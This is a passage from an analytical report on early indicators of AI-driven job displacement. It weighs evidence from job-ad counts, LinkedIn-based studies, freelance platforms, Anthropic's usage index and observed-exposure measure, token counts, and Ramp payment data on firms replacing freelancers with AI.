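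Other reports suggest the same, though most are equally anecdotal. According to S&P Global (2025), the Federal Reserve's November 2025 summary of regional business conditions mentioned "a few firms" where AI had replaced entry-level jobs or made existing workers productive enough to curb hiring. Lorica cites New York Fed findings that companies adopting AI retrain staff much more often than they lay them off. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs found sharper cuts in job openings in 2025 at companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce, but no link between exposure to AI and labor market outcomes across the economy.

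### Counts of advertisements

The job site Indeed compiles a daily, seasonally adjusted index of the number of advertisements it carries, with February 1, 2020 set at 100. Lightcast, a labor-data company, has broader coverage because it collects advertisements from many websites, but it has to identify which ones are for the same job and tries to delete the duplicates.

Job advertisement counts can be available within days. On December 9, 2025, FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, the St. Louis Fed's public copy of the index for software jobs, included data up to December 5. But the version updated on June 16, 2026 ended on May 1, a lag of more than six weeks. Indeed owns the data and requires permission to use them. In January 2021 it recalculated the index's entire history after changing its seasonal adjustment, and according to FRED, the revised figures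 may differ significantly from those first published.

Advertisements for software developers rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026, while advertisements overall fell 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. These latest readings contradict the claim that AI is steadily eliminating jobs in exposed occupations. Software advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level in mid-2026, however, while total advertisements were close to theirs.

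Indeed Hiring Lab also compared the change in advertisements for each occupation with that occupation's exposure to AI. Between May 2022 and May 2026, the more exposed an occupation was, the more its advertisements fell. Between May 2025 and May 2026 the relationship reversed, and the most exposed occupations generally recovered most. These are simple correlations that don't control for interest rates or any other factor, but they show that extrapolating from the first three years would have given the wrong prediction for the fourth.

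The recovery may not help beginners much. Senior roles account for 71% of the increase in software advertisements over the year to May 2026. The other 29% came from roles below senior level, which include mid-career jobs. Jobs with AI in the title, some of them senior, account for 37% of the increase. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2025 study by Simon, who found that entry-level advertisements had fallen more than 35% since January 2023. A 10-point increase in exposure predicted an 11% decline in entry-level demand and a 7% rise in senior demand within the same occupations.

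The payroll gap for young workers was still widening in June 2026, more than a year after software job advertisements began to recover. This could happen if employers now want experienced developers and few new graduates. If advertisements lead employment, total employment in exposed occupations should rise over the following year, whatever happens to young workers. If it doesn't, advertisements predict employment less well than the insurer calculated.

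### Online career profiles

Career profiles, mostly from the networking site LinkedIn, record the jobs people took, whereas advertisements show the hiring employers intend to do. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, collects each person's job titles, employers and dates, then estimates how senior each job is from the job itself and the person's work history and age.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used Revelio's profiles and advertisements to study 281,111 US firms and about 65 million workers between 2015 and early 2025. To find firms that had adopted generative AI, they searched 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to classify the 603,152 matches, and identified 131,845 as advertisements for someone to build AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one such advertisement. The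 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of employment, and more than half are in information or professional services.

The study compares adopters with other firms in four main ways:

| Comparison | Change in junior employment at adopters | Measured over |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors at adopters and at other firms | about −9% | six quarters from early 2023 |
| Juniors and seniors in the same firm, adopters against others | about −9% | six quarters from early 2023 |
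| Juniors in highly exposed and less exposed occupations, adopters against others | about −7% | end of 2022 to early 2025 |
| Before and after each firm's first AI-integration advertisement | about −8% | eight quarters |

Senior employment at adopters kept rising as it had before. Junior employment fell mainly because of reduced hiring, as in the ADP data, and juniors already employed left less often than before. An earlier version of the paper, listed under Lichtinger and Maasoum (2025), reported a 7.7% to 12% decline in junior employment and a 22% cut in junior hiring.

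The decline starts in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to be the cause because few firms can have automated much by then. The paper's suggested explanation is that firms cut hiring in anticipation. Another possibility is that large technology and consulting firms were cutting back after hiring too many people, and happened to adopt AI later. The first three comparisons can't fully exclude this, because they treat a firm as an adopter from the start even if it first advertised for an AI specialist in 2025. In the fourth, which is more convincing on this point, junior employment shows no unusual trend in the two years before a firm's first such advertisement and begins to fall about two quarters after it. The paper also allows for shocks to juniors in each industry and finds no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to interest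 rates.

If that two-quarter delay holds up, advertisements for AI specialists themselves give about six months' early warning. They would miss firms whose staff start using AI without any specialist, which the study calls silent adoption. Such firms end up in the comparison group, so the study may understate the effect. A 9% relative decline at adopters also does not mean that the economy lost those jobs, since other firms may have hired the same people, as seems to have happened in Denmark.

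Profiles reach researchers much later than advertisements do, because people often update them months after changing jobs. Someone who leaves a job without editing their profile still appears to hold it. For an analysis ending in March 2025, Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the data in May 2025 and the positions again in April 2026 to catch late updates. A dashboard could publish the same data within weeks, but the most recent months would be incomplete. LinkedIn users are also disproportionately managers and professionals. This bias stayed stable from 2021 to 2025, so it affects the size of a trend more than its direction.

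Some people doubt that such data show displacement. The investment firm SignalFire tracked careers across more than 80 million companies and found that the largest technology companies hired 25% fewer people in 2025 than in 2019, but 11% fewer engineers. According to ZURB, early-stage start-ups hired 7% more engineers than before the pandemic. If AI coding tools were the main reason for weak hiring, engineering hiring should have fallen the most. But these figures combine all levels of experience, so they don't rule out a loss of junior posts.

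### Freelance contracts

Freelancers should feel a change first, because a client who no longer needs a translator or a logo designer can stop ordering without notice or severance. Platforms such as Upwork record each job offer, contract and payment as it happens, so the reporting lag could be as short as a day, but outsiders have to wait for the platform to share its records or for researchers to collect what is public. The platforms also cover only a small and unusual part of the labor market, with clients and workers spread across the world.

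The best-known studies cover ChatGPT's first months. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in affected services, such as editing, with those in less affected ones. After ChatGPT's release, the affected group got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, and a strong record did not reduce the losses. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu) found that job offers for writing and coding on a large platform fell 21% within eight months of the release, relative to offers for work that depends on manual skills.

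These results are now mainly of historical interest. The AI of early 2023 could draft text and short pieces of code, but today's agents can complete whole projects of the kind clients post. A fall in freelance work in 2023 is also weak evidence about lead time, because nobody has shown that the same occupations later lost salaried jobs in the same order.

More recent evidence comes from companies that hire contractors, whether or not through platforms. Huxiu reports that nine of Anthropic's 58 clients had cut outside contracts for software, customer service, legal work and similar tasks. One financial company dropped more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. According to Faisal, Anthropic's researchers regard this as a possible early warning for the international business services industry. US payroll data would not include most of these contractors, so the harm may appear first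 in the national statistics of India or the Philippines.

### What can distort the counts

Firms advertise some posts that they don't intend to fill, perhaps to collect résumés or to look as if they are growing. If the share of such advertisements were constant, it would not affect the trend, but it probably rises when a firm freezes hiring and leaves its old advertisements up, which would hide the freeze. Recruitment agencies' advertisements are also misleading because they don't reflect the agencies' own hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger excluded the 1% of firms with the most advertisements per hire, and found on inspection that many were recruiting for other employers.

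One advertisement can also be for several jobs. If a call center used to hire 20 people from one advertisement and now hires five, it has cut recruitment by 75%, but the number of advertisements has not changed.

AI is also changing how people apply for jobs, which may reduce the number of advertisements even when employers hire as many people. According to Kelly Services, 74% of more than 400 US recruitment managers surveyed said that candidates were using AI in their job search. An employer who receives a thousand polished applications in a day may take the advertisement down sooner, or rely on referrals next time. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but it is probably largest for junior posts, which attract many similar applicants.

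The general hiring cycle is the biggest distortion. Software advertisements more than doubled in the 2022 boom, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025). By February 2025 they were about 35% below their level five years earlier, while advertisements overall were 10% above it. Hospitality and tourism advertisements were also down, by 18%, and AI is unlikely to be the cause. An economist at Indeed attributes the weak technology market partly to overstaffing after the pandemic, CIO Dive reports.

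Comparing junior with senior posts in the same firm removes some of these distortions. In an invented example, junior employment falls 6% and senior employment rises 4% at firms that adopt AI, while junior employment falls 1% and senior employment stays level at other firms. The gap is 10 points at adopters and 1 point at other firms, which leaves 9 points to explain. As in the within-firm ADP comparison, anything that affects everyone in a firm equally cancels out. So does a habit of cutting beginners first in a downturn, if all firms share it. Unfilled posts also cancel out of advertisement counts if they are equally common at both levels, and they never appear in career profiles.

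The comparison does not control for other factors that affect only juniors at the firms that adopt AI. The result would look the same if those firms also moved junior work abroad, or stopped hiring beginners because their offices were half empty. Group recruitment also remains a problem in advertisement counts, since a firm is more likely to use one advertisement to hire ten trainees than to hire ten directors.

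Changes in job titles can also distort the comparison between junior and senior employment. If a firm with ten junior and ten senior analysts renames one junior post as senior, it then has nine junior and eleven senior analysts. Junior employment has fallen 18% relative to senior employment, although the firm still employs the same 20 people. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked for this by tracking words such as "assistant" and "director" in job titles, along with the experience of people at each level, and found no shift large enough to explain their results. The check would need repeating now that employers are adding "AI" to many job titles.

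Job advertisements also describe what the person hired will do. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior advertisements relative to other firms, but not in senior ones. The junior result on its own is only marginally significant. Researchers could use the same method to see whether firms still advertise for people to approve spending, set prices or overrule a recommendation. A decline in those tasks in senior advertisements would be a closer measure of lost influence than any count of vacancies, although the job may not carry the authority advertised.

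## Usage records of AI companies

An AI company has a record of every request within seconds of receiving it. If an insurer starts using AI to write letters that its claims clerks used to write, the letters are in the AI company's logs on the first day, before the insurer changes its hiring plans. Payroll records and job advertisements would show the change later. But the public gets only the summaries that AI companies choose to publish, and their interest in selling their products may affect that choice.

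Anthropic publishes one of the most detailed summaries, the Anthropic Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to separate automation from augmentation in their payroll study. In July, Anthropic (2026) launched a tool for searching the data and repeated that the index reflects the use of Claude, not the labor market as a whole.

### How the index sorts requests

The index covers both people who chat with Claude and software that sends requests to Claude through an API, which lets one program use another. An insurer's claims system, for example, might send a request for each claim that arrives, without anyone typing it. For the January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million chat conversations and a million API requests from one week in November 2025.

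Claude itself sorts the anonymized transcripts by answering a fixed set of questions about each one. One question is which task the request matches in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A request to fix a fault in billing software would go under modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in both samples. Anthropic also builds groups from the requests themselves, which picks up uses that belong to no occupation, such as asking what to cook for dinner.

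Claude then labels how the person and the AI worked together:

| Type | What the user does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | hands over a task with little back-and-forth | automation |
| Feedback loop | hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | automation |
| Task iteration | works through the task together with Claude | augmentation |
| Learning | asks for information or an explanation | augmentation |
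| Validation | asks for feedback on their own work | augmentation |

About 3% of the chat conversations fitted neither category. A separate score from 1 to 5 measures Claude's autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. A task can count as automation and still score low on autonomy. For example, someone who asks for a French translation of a paragraph hands over the whole task, but the task involves few decisions. The autonomy score is probably more relevant to gradual disempowerment than the automation label.

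The labels are rough. Anthropic compared Claude's answers to the newer questions with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that staff were allowed to read because the users had sent feedback. For API requests, it used internal and artificial examples. It considers the measures accurate in direction but not exact. It also changed the model used for sorting between the September 2025 and January 2026 reports. It says such changes tend to have modest effects, but many of the shifts that the reports discuss are also modest.

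Privacy rules limit what the index can show early. Anthropic publishes data on a country, or on a task within a country, only if the data include at least 15 conversations from five accounts. A group built from users' requests must include at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. If three large insurers automated all their claims work next month, a group for claims work might not appear until many other insurers had done the same.

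API records also don't link a request to the ones before it, so one job that takes an AI agent 50 requests can look like 50 separate tasks. In its March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) explains that this happens with its coding agent, Claude Code, which splits work into smaller requests.

### A trend that reversed in three months

The share of chat conversations labeled automation rose for most of 2025 and then fell:

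| Sample | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | no figure |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |

In its September 2025 report, Anthropic described automated chat as having caught up with augmented chat. A warning set to trigger when automation overtook augmentation would have gone off, but three months later augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggests that new product features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation, though slower than the August figure indicated.

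In February 2026, the share of augmentation rose slightly again in chat, while the share of automation fell sharply among API requests, even though businesses were handing more coding to agents. Anthropic reports that coding was moving from chat to the API, where Claude Code had come to account for a large share of the sample. Claude may classify a request from the middle of a long coding session as collaboration because it sees the request in isolation. The spread of automated coding may therefore have contributed to the fall in the measured automation share, though Anthropic does not say how much of the fall this explains.

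### Chat, coding and API use in 2026

The June 2026 report draws on conversations from April and May. Anthropic now samples continuously instead of for one week at a time, so it can track use by the hour and detect changes in behavior faster than any government survey could. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by April 16 they had dropped sharply.

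In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends were for personal use. The most common results were explanations (17% of conversations) and documents and reports (15%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. When people used chat or Cowork for their jobs, 20% of conversations produced a document or report.

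A separate Anthropic analysis, summarized by The Decoder, covered 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026 at more than 600,000 organizations. The largest category was business processes and operations, with 33.4% of sessions. Anthropic describes much of this work as tasks that come with almost any office job but are rarely anyone's main responsibility. They are therefore hard to match to an occupation, and automating them could save a great deal of time without removing any particular person's job.

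People delegate more to Claude Code than to chat or Cowork. Its average autonomy score is 0.37 points higher, and Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the difference to people handing over more of the work on the same kinds of task. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code users also choose more capable models, but the gap is still 0.26 points among sessions that use Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model. Someone who moves from chat to an agent therefore tends to give up many chances to change the result, even when their task and job title stay the same.

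In November 2025, 74% of API requests were for work, compared with 46% of chats. In the three months to February 2026, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic. One was finding and writing to potential business customers, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades. An early warning system should detect growth like this because it shows which work is being automated and when. However, the growth doesn't show how many salespeople or traders used to do the work, or whether their firms still employ them.

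Anthropic has since published narrower studies, including one on scientists and other researchers, released on November 5, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6% of their working time. A task's share of AI use is therefore a poor guide to its share of working time.

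The general index is published with a longer delay than its hourly samples suggest. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update, and the newest general figures were more than five months old. The company may have almost instant data, but everyone else had to wait far longer than the three weeks it takes to publish the official jobs report.

### Observed exposure

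Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, introduced observed exposure in March 2026 to measure how much of an occupation's work people already do with AI. They start with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that the ADP study also used. In that scheme a task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory keep the tasks that score above zero and check which of them appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. They then add up the results, roughly as follows:

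observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight)

The weight is 1 if the use is fully automated, 0.5 if it is augmentation, and 0 if the task is infeasible for AI or too rare in the data. Suppose a claims clerk spends 40% of the day entering data from documents, 20% writing letters and 40% on the phone. If AI use is fully automated for data entry, augmentation for letters and negligible for phone calls, the clerk's observed exposure is 40% × 1 + 20% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 50%.

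Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero observed exposure. For computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical ratings covered 94% of tasks, while observed exposure was 33%. The gap arises partly because law, existing software and the need for human checks slow adoption. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed anyone using Claude for it.

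Observed exposure matches official employment projections slightly better than the theoretical ratings do. For each 10-point increase in observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth in an occupation between 2024 and 2034. The theoretical ratings show no such relationship. But agreement between two forecasts is weak support, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections added little predictive value beyond simply extending existing trends.

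The half weight for augmentation is a judgment call, and the clerk's score would be 40% with zero weight or 60% with full weight. A more serious weakness is that the ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023. If AI can now do a task that the raters thought impossible for it, the task still counts as zero, however often people use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3% of use in the data behind the measure, but that share could grow as agents improve.

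The measure also doesn't account for how often Claude succeeds. The January report includes a version that does, and the results for some occupations changed substantially. Claude covered only two of nine tasks for data entry workers, but one of those takes up most of their day, and Claude usually does it successfully. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but they spend most of their time on laboratory work that it can't do. The success rates are Claude's own estimates, so they need outside checks before anyone relies on them.

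### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who have no exposure. They used the government's household survey, which records an unemployed person's previous occupation. The unemployment gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT, and the small rise among exposed workers could have been due to chance.

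They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. That rate was about 3%, so a white-collar equivalent of the 2007 to 2009 recession, which doubled unemployment, would show up clearly. But the exposed group is a quarter of the US labor force, and one percent of it is more than 400,000 people. Several hundred thousand exposed workers could therefore lose their jobs and still be looking for work before the method gave a reliable signal.

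The method also misses people who have stopped looking for work and graduates who never found a first job, who have no previous occupation on record. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they enter highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% less than in 2022. The drop is barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no similar drop. This supports the ADP finding with different employment data, though some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

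In a July 2026 essay with newer data, McCrory still found no relative worsening in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, according to Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years.

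McCrory's finding is good evidence against mass displacement by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about later years and about people's influence at work. McCrory also accepted that hiring had softened for young workers in exposed jobs. Because the comparison measures the difference between two groups, it would miss a rise in unemployment that affected both equally, for example if displaced office workers took jobs that less exposed workers would otherwise have had.

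### What OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenRouter publish

People in computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, compared with 4% of US workers. Records from other companies should help to correct for this skew, but each company counts something different.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) sorted about a million conversations from consumer accounts. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. It divides messages into asking for information or advice (49%), asking ChatGPT to produce something (40%) and expressing a view or feeling (11%). Asking for a finished letter resembles Anthropic's directive type, but the two companies' categories differ, so the 40% can't be compared with Anthropic's automation share. The study leaves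 out business accounts and API traffic, where a company replacing staff with software would be most likely to appear.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) matched 200,000 conversations from 2024 with the company's Copilot chatbot to O*NET work activities, classifying separately what the user wanted to achieve and what the AI did. If an accountant asks how to get a printer working, for example, the user's activity is operating office equipment, while the AI's is giving technical advice, which would otherwise be the work of technical support. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. The Anthropic method matches each conversation to a task without separating the two, so it may not show whose work the AI is doing.

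OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from many companies through one account. It publishes token counts for each model daily, so its data is more current than the other usage records, and it can be used to track customers who switch between models. But it covers only developers who use it, so large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear. Token counts also don't show what task a model was used for.

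### Why token counts mislead

If an AI company processes twelve times as many tokens as a year ago, but the average task uses six times as many, the number of tasks has only doubled. Using token counts to measure work done would overstate its growth by a factor of six.

Tokens per task have risen a great deal. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that the average request grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in less than two years, and the average answer from about 150 to about 400, for a combined increase of nearly four times. Tokens per task probably rose even more, because an agent sends many requests to finish one task and often includes the same files and instructions each time. For example, an agent that rereads a 10,000-token contract at each of 20 steps processes 200,000 tokens from a single document.

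Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for that text too. A customer who switches to a model that reasons at greater length may use several times as many tokens to produce the same letter. With a more efficient model, token use could fall even as AI took on more work.

Token use also depends on the kind of output. In the June 2026 report, work conversations about building apps used more than three times the tokens of the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth. One app could therefore count for as much as 15 explanations. Anthropic found that token use tends to rise with the wages of the occupation that normally does the task, so tokens do partly reflect value, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about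 one twentieth as many tokens.

Revenue also depends on price. If the price per token in the first example fell by three-quarters, customers would spend three times as much as before (12 × 0.25 = 3). A company could then report twelvefold growth in tokens, threefold growth in revenue or twofold growth in tasks for the same year. Lower prices also lead customers to use AI for work that nobody would have paid for earlier. A call center that once had a supervisor listen to one call in fifty might have AI review them all. The 49 additional reviews in every fifty add tokens but replace no one's work.

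When customers change provider, a company's records can show AI use rising or falling even if total use hasn't changed. Anthropic's API sample contains only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so a bank that starts buying Claude through a cloud company would disappear from it. A firm that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company. No reliable total of AI use exists. It would need figures from all the main providers and cloud companies, using the same definition of a task.

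Hours have some of the same problems as tokens. Wilmers and colleagues report that interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour its employees worked in August 2026, but an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

### Whether someone would have been paid

Usage records can show roughly when people began to delegate a kind of task to AI and whether they still guide the work step by step. Labor statistics can't show this until employment changes, and may not show it even then. Anthropic suggests that when a kind of task moves from chat to the API, the jobs that include it may be closer to changing. For example, a company that connects its inbox to an API may no longer need the employee who answered customer emails by pasting them into a chatbot.

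Coding is the best test of this idea so far, and the result is mixed. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in API traffic and fell by 18% in chat, so the move from chat to the API was well under way. Employment of young software developers has fallen, as the theory predicts, but total job advertisements for developers rose over roughly the same period. The usage data correctly indicated that the occupation was changing, but not whether employers would want more or fewer developers.

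The logs don't record what would have happened without AI. Someone who asks Claude to draft a will might otherwise have hired a lawyer, used a printed form or had no will at all, and the request looks the same in each case. The January report raises a similar problem with teaching. A conversation may match the task of giving a lecture, but it is unclear whether any teacher spends less time lecturing as a result.

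Anthropic has Claude estimate whether the user could have completed the task alone. In November 2025, Claude judged that users could have done so for 82% of software development requests. This measures only ability, and a manager who could write a report might still have paid an analyst to do it. Managers seem to use Claude for work usually done by people in other jobs. They made up 23% of respondents to the 2026 survey, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. They may be using Claude for some work they would once have given to junior staff.

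In the survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 27% said that AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. This is direct evidence that AI replaces some paid work, but it doesn't show how many hours or dollars of work are replaced. The respondents were also unusually keen users, and only 12% were women. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users, right after a task, who would have done it without AI and at what price. The answers would be imperfect because people are poor at imagining alternatives, but they would measure displacement more directly than token counts do.

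## Business spending and payments made by AI agents

A customer's accounts are better evidence of what it has stopped buying than an AI company's logs. If an insurer stops paying a freelance translator in the month it starts paying for Claude, both changes appear in its card payments and bank transfers. The companies that process these payments have the records within days, and economists have already used such records to track one crisis.

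### The 2020 tracker

Opportunity Insights, a research group directed by the economist Raj Chetty, launched a public tracker of the US economy in May 2020 so that policymakers would not have to wait weeks for figures (Opportunity Insights, 2020). Card processors, payroll firms, job-posting sites and financial companies supplied anonymized data. *Real-Time Economics* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) describes the automated system that turned this data into public statistics as it arrived.

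The tracker soon showed that high-income people had cut their spending most. In the team's July 2020 presentation, *How Did COVID-19 and Stabilization Policies Affect Spending and Employment?*, spending by the top quarter by income first fell 31%, or $3.1 billion a day, and spending by the bottom quarter fell 23%, or $1.0 billion a day. By early summer, the top quarter's spending was still down 17%, and the bottom quarter's only 3%. Official retail figures could not have shown this difference because they come from shops, which don't know their customers' incomes. The early cut in spending by high-income people is still the first finding in *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, the version that Chetty, Friedman and Stepner (2023) published.

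No card processor's customers are typical of the whole country. The team dealt with this mainly by comparing each private series with comparable official surveys, such as those of retail sales or employment, and by removing jumps caused by clients joining or leaving a data provider. This works well when a comparable official series exists and the shock is large. A 31% fall is visible in almost any sample, however skewed. But if AI reduced spending on contractors by 2% a year, a small error in the correction could hide the decline, and a similar error could show a decline that hadn't happened.

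### How many firms pay for AI

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption based on more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when that business pays for an AI product, and it identifies these payments from merchant names and the text of receipts and invoices. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reported an adoption rate of 56.8% for October 2026. It was published on November 11, less than two weeks after the month ended.

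Survey estimates of how many organizations use AI vary widely. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which collects survey results, reports that 88% of organizations used AI for at least one purpose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026).

| Source | What counts as use | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | a business used AI in the past two weeks | 17% to 20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
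| Ramp | a customer of Ramp paid for AI that month | 56.8% | October 2026 |
| Stanford AI Index | an organization used AI for at least one purpose | 88% | 2025 |

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the undercount to the old wording of the bureau's question. The official adoption rate stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years under that wording. But even with the new wording, the bureau's rate is well under half of Ramp's.

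Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Ramp's customers, whom Ramp's *Ara Answers* describes as "tech-forward, not just tech". Reweighting by size and industry could easily correct for too many large firms or software companies, but it could not close the gap, because Ramp's customers seem keener on AI than similar firms elsewhere. In September, 50% of Ramp's small businesses paid for AI, as did 33% of its hotels and restaurants, the lowest rate of any sector it lists. Both figures are far above the Census Bureau's rate for all businesses. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which also uses payments, found that its 2025 cohort of small firms took six months to reach a 10% adoption rate, and that newer firms adopted AI fastest.

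Payment data also undercount AI use. Ramp acknowledges that it can't count firms that use free tools or employees who use personal accounts for work. JPMorganChase adds that payment data miss AI features built into other software. If an insurer's claims system gains an AI assistant in an update, the insurer keeps paying the same software bill and no AI purchase appears in the data.

Surveys of workers usually give higher rates of AI use than the Census Bureau's, and they disagree with one another. A survey that counts anyone who has tried AI at work will report far more users than one that counts only daily users. The rate also depends on whether it is a share of firms or of workers. If nine firms have five workers each, another has 455, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

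For an early warning, the trend matters more than the level, provided the sample stays comparable. Ramp's data are not entirely comparable over time, because the sample grew from about 70,000 firms in June 2026 to 85,000 in the fall, and Ramp changed its method in June to better track payments to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much they spend

A firm of 50 people with one chatbot subscription counts as an adopter, just like a firm that runs AI agents all day. In June, Ramp therefore started to emphasize spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains the change by saying that adoption is "rapidly approaching 100%", although at the past year's pace Ramp's index would take another three and a half years to reach 100%.

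AI spending is extremely uneven across firms. In October the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A change at a few dozen such companies could shift total spending even if nothing changed at the typical employer.

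Ramp has also begun to divide AI spending by department, which may be more useful as a warning. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October. Customer support's share had risen to 13.3%, from 0.8% in June, possibly because firms were introducing chatbots. The ADP records show falling employment among young workers in customer service, so a rise in AI spending there is worth following. But the department data are new, and spending is so concentrated that a few large buyers could have caused the jump.

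Spending can also understate growth in use. Among firms that use Ramp's token-tracking product, the number of tokens rose 37% in the four weeks to October 23, but spending on them rose only 9% because prices fell. Late transactions can also change earlier figures. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* raised the July figure for the top 1% of firms from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000 after more payments arrived.

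### Firms that replaced freelancers

Ryan Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, used the same payment records to test whether firms buy AI in place of labor. For *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), he selected firms that had paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. He then tracked their payments to those marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic until the third quarter of 2025. Earlier studies used the platforms' own job data, which don't show what else a client buys.

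Marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, and the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later. These figures alone don't connect the two changes, so Stevens divided firms into four groups by how much of their spending went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. His reasoning was that heavy users of freelancers had the most to gain from trying AI. He fitted this equation twice, once for each kind of spending:

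share of spending = firm term + quarter term + group-and-quarter term

The firm and quarter terms control for each firm's usual habits and for shocks common to all firms, much as in the ADP study. The last term measures how much each group changed relative to the firms that had relied least on freelancers.

By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the marketplace share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points. They also began buying AI earlier. Stevens estimates that they replaced each dollar cut from freelancer spending with three cents of AI spending. This estimate is rough, since the rounded results give about five cents and the 20- to 25-fold saving he reports implies four or five. For the next group the figure is 30 cents, based on an effect that is statistically significant only in the final quarter.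 He thinks the true figure lies between the two groups' estimates, which differ tenfold.

The pattern fits substitution, but it could have other causes. Freelance work is often temporary. A start-up that paid freelancers to build its website in the spring of 2022 would be among the heaviest users, and its payments would drop when the site was finished, with or without ChatGPT. Any group chosen for unusually high spending in one quarter will tend to spend less later. Stevens also found that the heaviest users had been spending significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021, which suggests that their decline started before ChatGPT. He replies, correctly, that the later drop is much larger and more persistent, but finished projects would also cause a lasting drop.

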